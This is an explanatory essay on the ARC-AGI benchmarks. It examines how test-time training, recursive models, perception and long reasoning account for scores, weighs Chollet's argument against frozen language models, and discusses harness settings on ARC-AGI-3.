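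Even VARC's best score here is well below the 54.5% of Hu and colleagues, who used the smaller test-time budget. Their synthetic pairs probably explain most of the gap. Training before the test therefore accounts for a large share of the best results. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each combination only once, so small differences mean little. They also included no condition without test-time training, so their experiment compares only different amounts of it.

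### Where the Tiny Recursive Model's score comes from

TRM seemed to offer a different explanation for success on ARC, that repeatedly revising an answer amounts to reasoning. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) tested this on a public version of the network, which scored 38.25% after the first round of revision and 40.5% after the last. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each task helped much more, raising the score from 29.25% to 40%. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that the elaborate architecture of TRM's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, did little better than an ordinary transformer of similar size, though repeated refinement helped, especially during training.

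Each puzzle also has an identifier, which selects an embedding for that puzzle. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the identifiers with blank or random ones, the score dropped to zero. In its original form, TRM trains on the demonstrations of the test puzzles together with the training puzzles, and it stores part of what it learns about each puzzle in the embedding, so with the wrong identifier it applies the wrong rule. This could explain the drop even if TRM hadn't memorised the answers. It also means that TRM can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

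According to mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, TRM's embeddings contain on the order of 100 million trained weights, which the figure of 7 million leaves out. mvakde trained an ordinary small transformer without recursion and got 44%, about the same as TRM. The transformer got only 20% when trained on each puzzle separately.

That seems to conflict with VARC, which scored higher with separate training on each test puzzle (54.5%) than with joint training on all of them (44.8%). The difference is that VARC had already been trained before it saw the test puzzles. Without that earlier training, joint training was slightly better for VARC too, at 29.1% against 26.4%. A network with no earlier training can learn general skills from the other test puzzles, but one that already has those skills may lose some of them by training on so many new puzzles at once.

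### Whether the network learns the rule

A higher score after test-time training doesn't prove that a network has learned a puzzle's rule, because it might only have become used to the format of the grids. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports a direct check on this, using per-puzzle LoRA training of a 7-billion-parameter model, once with the correct demonstration outputs and once with randomised ones. Correct outputs raised the score from 2% to 10%, while randomised outputs left it at 2%, so the gain evidently depended on the real relation between inputs and outputs. But this was a single run on 40 puzzles, and the gain was only about three puzzles.

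*Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (Deliège, Beger and colleagues, 2026) studied what test-time training changes inside VARC. The researchers froze the main network and trained only the task embedding, which is less than 0.01% of the parameters. VARC solved 17% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles this way. Since the main network didn't change, it must already have been able to carry out the rules of those puzzles, and training only had to select the right one for each puzzle.

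The embeddings found this way also held information about the rules. On simple artificial puzzles with 15 known rules, a linear classifier identified the rule from the embedding every time. After ordinary test-time training, which also updates the main network, it was right only 11.3% of the time, close to the 6.7% expected by chance. During that training, the embedding often stayed near its random starting point while the main network adapted to it.

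So VARC solves some tasks by selecting a rule it can already execute, but most of its successes need changes to the main network. Deliège and colleagues found that embeddings alone could handle new combinations between the rules in training, but not rules beyond that range. It is still unclear whether the changed network has learned the intended rule or a shortcut that happens to give the right grid.

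### The perception objection

Another possibility is that solvers fail at ARC mainly because they misread the grids, not because they can't work out the rules. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued this from tests of vision-language models, which take images as input, in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*. They had a model describe each image in words without seeing the puzzle's other images, then solve the puzzle with the descriptions added. This raised GPT-4o's score on Mini-ARC, a set of smaller ARC-style puzzles, from 8.05% to 20.13%. Scores on two other visual reasoning tests rose by 11 and 12.5 points. Wang and colleagues also inspected the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to perception.

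The 80% figure is probably somewhat too high an estimate of the failures that better perception would fix. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest mistake, so when a model misread a grid, they counted only a perception failure, even if the model would also have missed the rule. Writing descriptions also gives the model more text to work with, which may help with reasoning too. Even with descriptions, GPT-4o failed on about 80% of the Mini-ARC puzzles.

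They didn't test ARC-AGI itself or any model with test-time training. Their explanation also can't apply in the same form to language models that receive grids as digits, since those models get every cell's colour exactly. These models can still have trouble recognising that scattered digits form a single object, or that two cells are in the same column.

The experiments on small networks support a weaker version of the objection. VARC's score doubled when Hu and colleagues gave it a design suited to images, and mvakde's transformer fell from 44% to 24% when its positions no longer reflected the layout of the grid. Both networks trained on the test puzzles' demonstrations throughout, so this training didn't make up for a poor representation of space. It may still improve perception somewhat, because it gives a network practice at recognising a puzzle's shapes as well as at applying its rule.

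## Chollet's argument and the scores of frontier models

Retraining clearly helps small and medium-sized models with ARC puzzles. Chollet's own claim is much broader: a model that stops learning when its training ends can't be generally intelligent, however large it is. He explained why in June 2024, on the day the ARC Prize opened, to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. The argument goes roughly like this:

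1. Training stores patterns in a network's weights. In a language model these include a vast number of small reusable procedures, which Chollet calls programs.
2. When a frozen model meets a problem, it can only fetch a stored program and apply it, or combine stored programs in simple ways.
3. People constantly face situations that no stored program fits, because the world keeps changing and the number of possible tasks is unlimited.
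4. To handle such a situation, a system has to put together a new program on the spot.
5. So more pretraining makes a model more skilled, but it won't by itself make the model generally intelligent.

One of Chollet's examples is the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed with a shift of nine. A solver that had learned the general method would find nine no harder than three.

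Step 2 is the most doubtful. Patel pointed out that Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers using a grammar book and a dictionary in its input. Chollet replied that the model had presumably found a suitable template in its enormous training data. He may have been right, but he could say the same about almost any success by a language model. He also accepted that language models generalise to some degree, because they have to compress what they learn into a limited number of weights. So he and Patel disagreed mainly about how far this generalisation goes.

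Step 2 is also ambiguous. Chollet described how people normally used language models: "The model is frozen. You're just prompting it and getting an answer." This describes two separate limits, that the weights don't change and that the model answers without working on the problem first. Most models in early 2024 had both, so their low ARC scores couldn't show which one mattered. Models that reason at length before answering have only the first limit.

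### What Chollet made of MindsAI's entry

Patel suggested that Jack Cole's score of about 35%, from a model with only 240 million parameters, meant that language models would soon solve ARC. Chollet instead said that fine-tuning on each test problem was "really what's unlocking performance" and that without it the score would be 1% or 2%. Cole and Osman later measured somewhat higher scores for the frozen model, but they too found that this fine-tuning made the largest difference.

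Chollet was less impressed by the millions of generated puzzles in the model's earlier training. He said that a five-year-old does well on ARC without any such practice, and that trying to anticipate the contents of the test defeats its purpose. Yet Cole and Osman's results suggest that retraining worked as well as it did partly because the model had already trained on these puzzles.

Chollet also described Cole's fine-tuning as a form of program synthesis. Traditional program search builds deep combinations from a set of 100 to 200 basic operations, whereas fine-tuning builds shallow combinations from the millions of building blocks in a language model. The VARC experiments fit this description in the cases where training the task embedding alone was enough, but nobody has shown that changes to the main network assemble stored programs.

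*ARC Prize 2024* repeats the comparison and adds two forecasts. Chollet and his co-authors expected test-time training to become the main way language models improve on tasks outside their pretraining, and to become popular from 2026. They also expected every frontier AI system to use program synthesis and related search methods within 12 to 24 months.

### o3 and the move to test-time adaptation

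In June 2024 Chollet told Patel he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.5% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the 87.5% run used 1,024 samples and cost about $4,560 per puzzle. With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 per puzzle, while paying a person to solve one costs about $5. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without this training. OpenAI later released a different version of o3, so these scores apply only to the preview version.

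In the post, Chollet described earlier language models as limited to "memorize, fetch, apply" and wrote that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm". In his view, o3 searches among possible chains of thought, each of which works like a program in ordinary language, and probably uses another model to judge them. He called this speculation because OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. The scores show that a model can do well on new puzzles without changing its weights, but not that it does so by program search.

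In a 2025 talk, Chollet said that AI research moved to test-time adaptation in 2024. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes test-time adaptation as methods that let a model modify its own state while it works on an unfamiliar problem.

### Whether Chollet changed his mind

There is a good case that he didn't. Adaptation was already central to his 2019 definition of intelligence. He also told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw enough cases in which a model meets a truly new task and "can actually adapt on the fly". He said this standard applied to any AI technique. When o3 seemed to meet it, he said so immediately.

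Chollet had also called language models "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI". He argued that a network trained in the usual way could generalise only locally. To generalise more broadly, he said, "you have to move to a different type of model". He favoured a search through explicit programs, with neural networks suggesting promising steps.

o3 is a language model that writes text. In his December post, Chollet acknowledged two differences from the system he had proposed. A chain of thought can't run on the demonstrations as a Python program can, so another model has to judge it and may judge it wrongly. He also believed that o3 depended on human-made examples of reasoning and couldn't acquire the skill independently.

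Chollet kept his standard but changed his view of what could meet it. By calling a chain of thought a program, he can count o3 as a success for program search, but in June he had used "program" to mean a structure of logical operations much like computer code.

Patel had also relayed a forecast from people more optimistic about language models. They expected developers to add deliberate reasoning within a couple of years by rewarding reasoning that led to correct answers. Chollet replied that this was "the very hard and unobvious part". The optimists were closer on this point, but they agreed with him that larger pretrained models would not be enough, so o3 doesn't refute his conclusion.

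Chollet is also still pursuing the hybrid design. According to The Decoder, his research lab, Ndea, is working on a system that uses neural networks to suggest building blocks from a growing library and symbolic search to assemble them into a program for each new problem.

### Is the category too broad?

"Test-time adaptation" covers weight updates, program search and long chains of reasoning. Chollet and colleagues group much the same methods under another name, "refinement loops", and add software that repeatedly calls a commercial model and checks its answers. In its analysis of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize wrote that "refinement is intelligence". Almost any system that does well on ARC will fit such a broad category, which makes it hard for a high score to count as evidence against Chollet's theory.

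It's also unclear where adaptation begins. A frozen model's internal activity changes with every input, so in a loose sense even a model that answers immediately modifies its state. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle. They take the longer reasoning as a sign of more exploration and checking. But 96 tokens leave very little room for a search, and counting that as adaptation would make it hard to distinguish adaptation from retrieval.

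The best reply is that the argument did rule out one result in advance, a high score from a model that had more pretraining but still answered directly. GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In his 2025 talk, Chollet cited GPT-4.5, a much larger model, which reached only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2. A score of 80% would have refuted him. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet still maintained that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

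This reply works, but it supports only the modest claim that pretraining followed by an immediate answer isn't enough. It gives no reason to expect weight updates or program search to beat long reasoning. The evidence also comes from older models. A good test would be to run a 2026 model on new grid puzzles with its reasoning turned off. Even then, a high score might come from the model's training in reasoning rather than its pretraining.

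### Frontier models on all three versions

Frontier models now score nearly perfectly on every version of ARC-AGI. These figures, in per cent, come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also includes weaker models.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, September | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.4 |
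| Inkling 2 Small, November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

These models reason with frozen weights, so frozen weights are not what kept earlier models from solving ARC puzzles. Step 2 of Chollet's argument is therefore wrong if it refers to the weights alone, but it can still be right about models that answer immediately.

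The scores are also relevant to the two forecasts in *ARC Prize 2024*. Frontier systems did adopt long reasoning, which Chollet regards as a form of search, but test-time training has so far not become the main technique behind the highest scores.

### Why the setup matters so much on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model the game and controls what information it keeps from earlier moves. Researchers began arguing about this soon after the launch. According to Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models*, a harness from Duke University raised Claude's score on one game variant from 0.25% to 97.1%. ARC Prize continued to base its official scores on the standard setup.

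In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made the more general complaint that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

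OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the model's reasoning and using "compaction", which replaces a long history with a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester had scored 48%.

Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses that developers build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if any customer can use them and the tester reports the settings and the cost. This distinction is sensible because a harness with built-in knowledge of the games could leave the model with less to learn.

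ARC Prize then began to report two scores. In its standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the "Provider Adapter" setup, its reasoning also carries over between moves, and the software summarises long histories. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, ARC Prize gives scores of 62.7% for the standard setup and 99.9% for the adapter. The adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Faisal reports that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored roughly 70% in the standard setup and reached 100% only with the adapter.

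The model has the same weights in both runs, so the gap comes from how much of what it has worked out it can still use on the next move. Deleting its reasoning is a bit like discarding a LoRA adapter halfway through a puzzle. A model can therefore adapt substantially without weight updates, as long as it keeps a good record of what it has learned.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. The rules and shorthand resemble the symbolic programs that Chollet wanted, except that a language model wrote them without a separate search system. The model can also test its rules by making a move and seeing what happens, which gives it the contact with reality that Chollet thought o3 lacked.

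It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from preserved reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That run should have had little private reasoning to preserve. Keeping a fuller history and summarising it well may matter more, or the model may do better in the format OpenAI used to train it.

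The 96.7% score is also hard to fit into Chollet's division between static and adaptive models. In 2024 he treated prompting a frozen model as the standard case of a system that doesn't adapt. But a model that learns a game from the growing record in its input, with little private reasoning, is doing something close to in-context learning. His description suits a single question and answer much better than a game in which each move brings new information.

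### Does reasoning depend on what a model already knows?

In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues gave another explanation for the success of reasoning models. They argued that these models reason well only in areas their training data covers, a limit human reasoning doesn't have. On this view, a model can solve a hidden puzzle it hasn't memorised because it was trained on so many puzzles of the same kind.

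Their main evidence came from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave it puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, yet its reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The model had evidently learned a lot about ARC. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had intended this, or how much it had raised the score.

The 2026 scores on the grid puzzles don't show whether Chollet's claim is right, because it predicts high scores on a familiar format. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test, and the early results seemed to support the claim. GPT-5.6 had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 but scored 7.8% on the new games, though the low score was partly due to the harness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and about 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at the grid puzzles doesn't reliably carry over to unfamiliar games. The gap on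 ARC-AGI-3 could also reflect the setup, or how well each model keeps track of a long game.

By November, eight months after ARC-AGI-3 appeared, models from three companies had scored above 97% on it. The models may have become much better at learning unfamiliar games, or their developers may have trained them on many similar games, as contestants had done with synthetic grid puzzles. Either would produce high scores on hidden games, and telling them apart would require detailed information about the training data.

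A stronger claim, that reasoning models can't learn efficiently in a new setting, now looks doubtful. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But action counts, like scores on the grid puzzles, don't measure how much a system practiced beforehand.

Chollet and colleagues also predicted that solving the grid puzzles accurately would mainly take engineering, while solving them efficiently would require new scientific ideas. Within a year, the winning contest entry had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 on modest hardware. Chollet and colleagues were right about accuracy but probably too pessimistic about efficiency, unless the winning system contains a new idea that others have yet to recognise.

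### What ARC-AGI-4 could test

According to The Next Web, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote of GPT-6 Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". In the o3 post, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Frontier models score close to 100% on all three versions of ARC-AGI, so the organisers need a new kind of task to show that this gap still exists.

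Case and Danger outline how their symbolic solver might extend to later versions of ARC-AGI, and describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. The knowledge-coverage claim would be supported if the best models of the time start near zero on ARC-AGI-4 and improve only after developers have had months to train for it. High scores in the first few days would be strong evidence against the claim.
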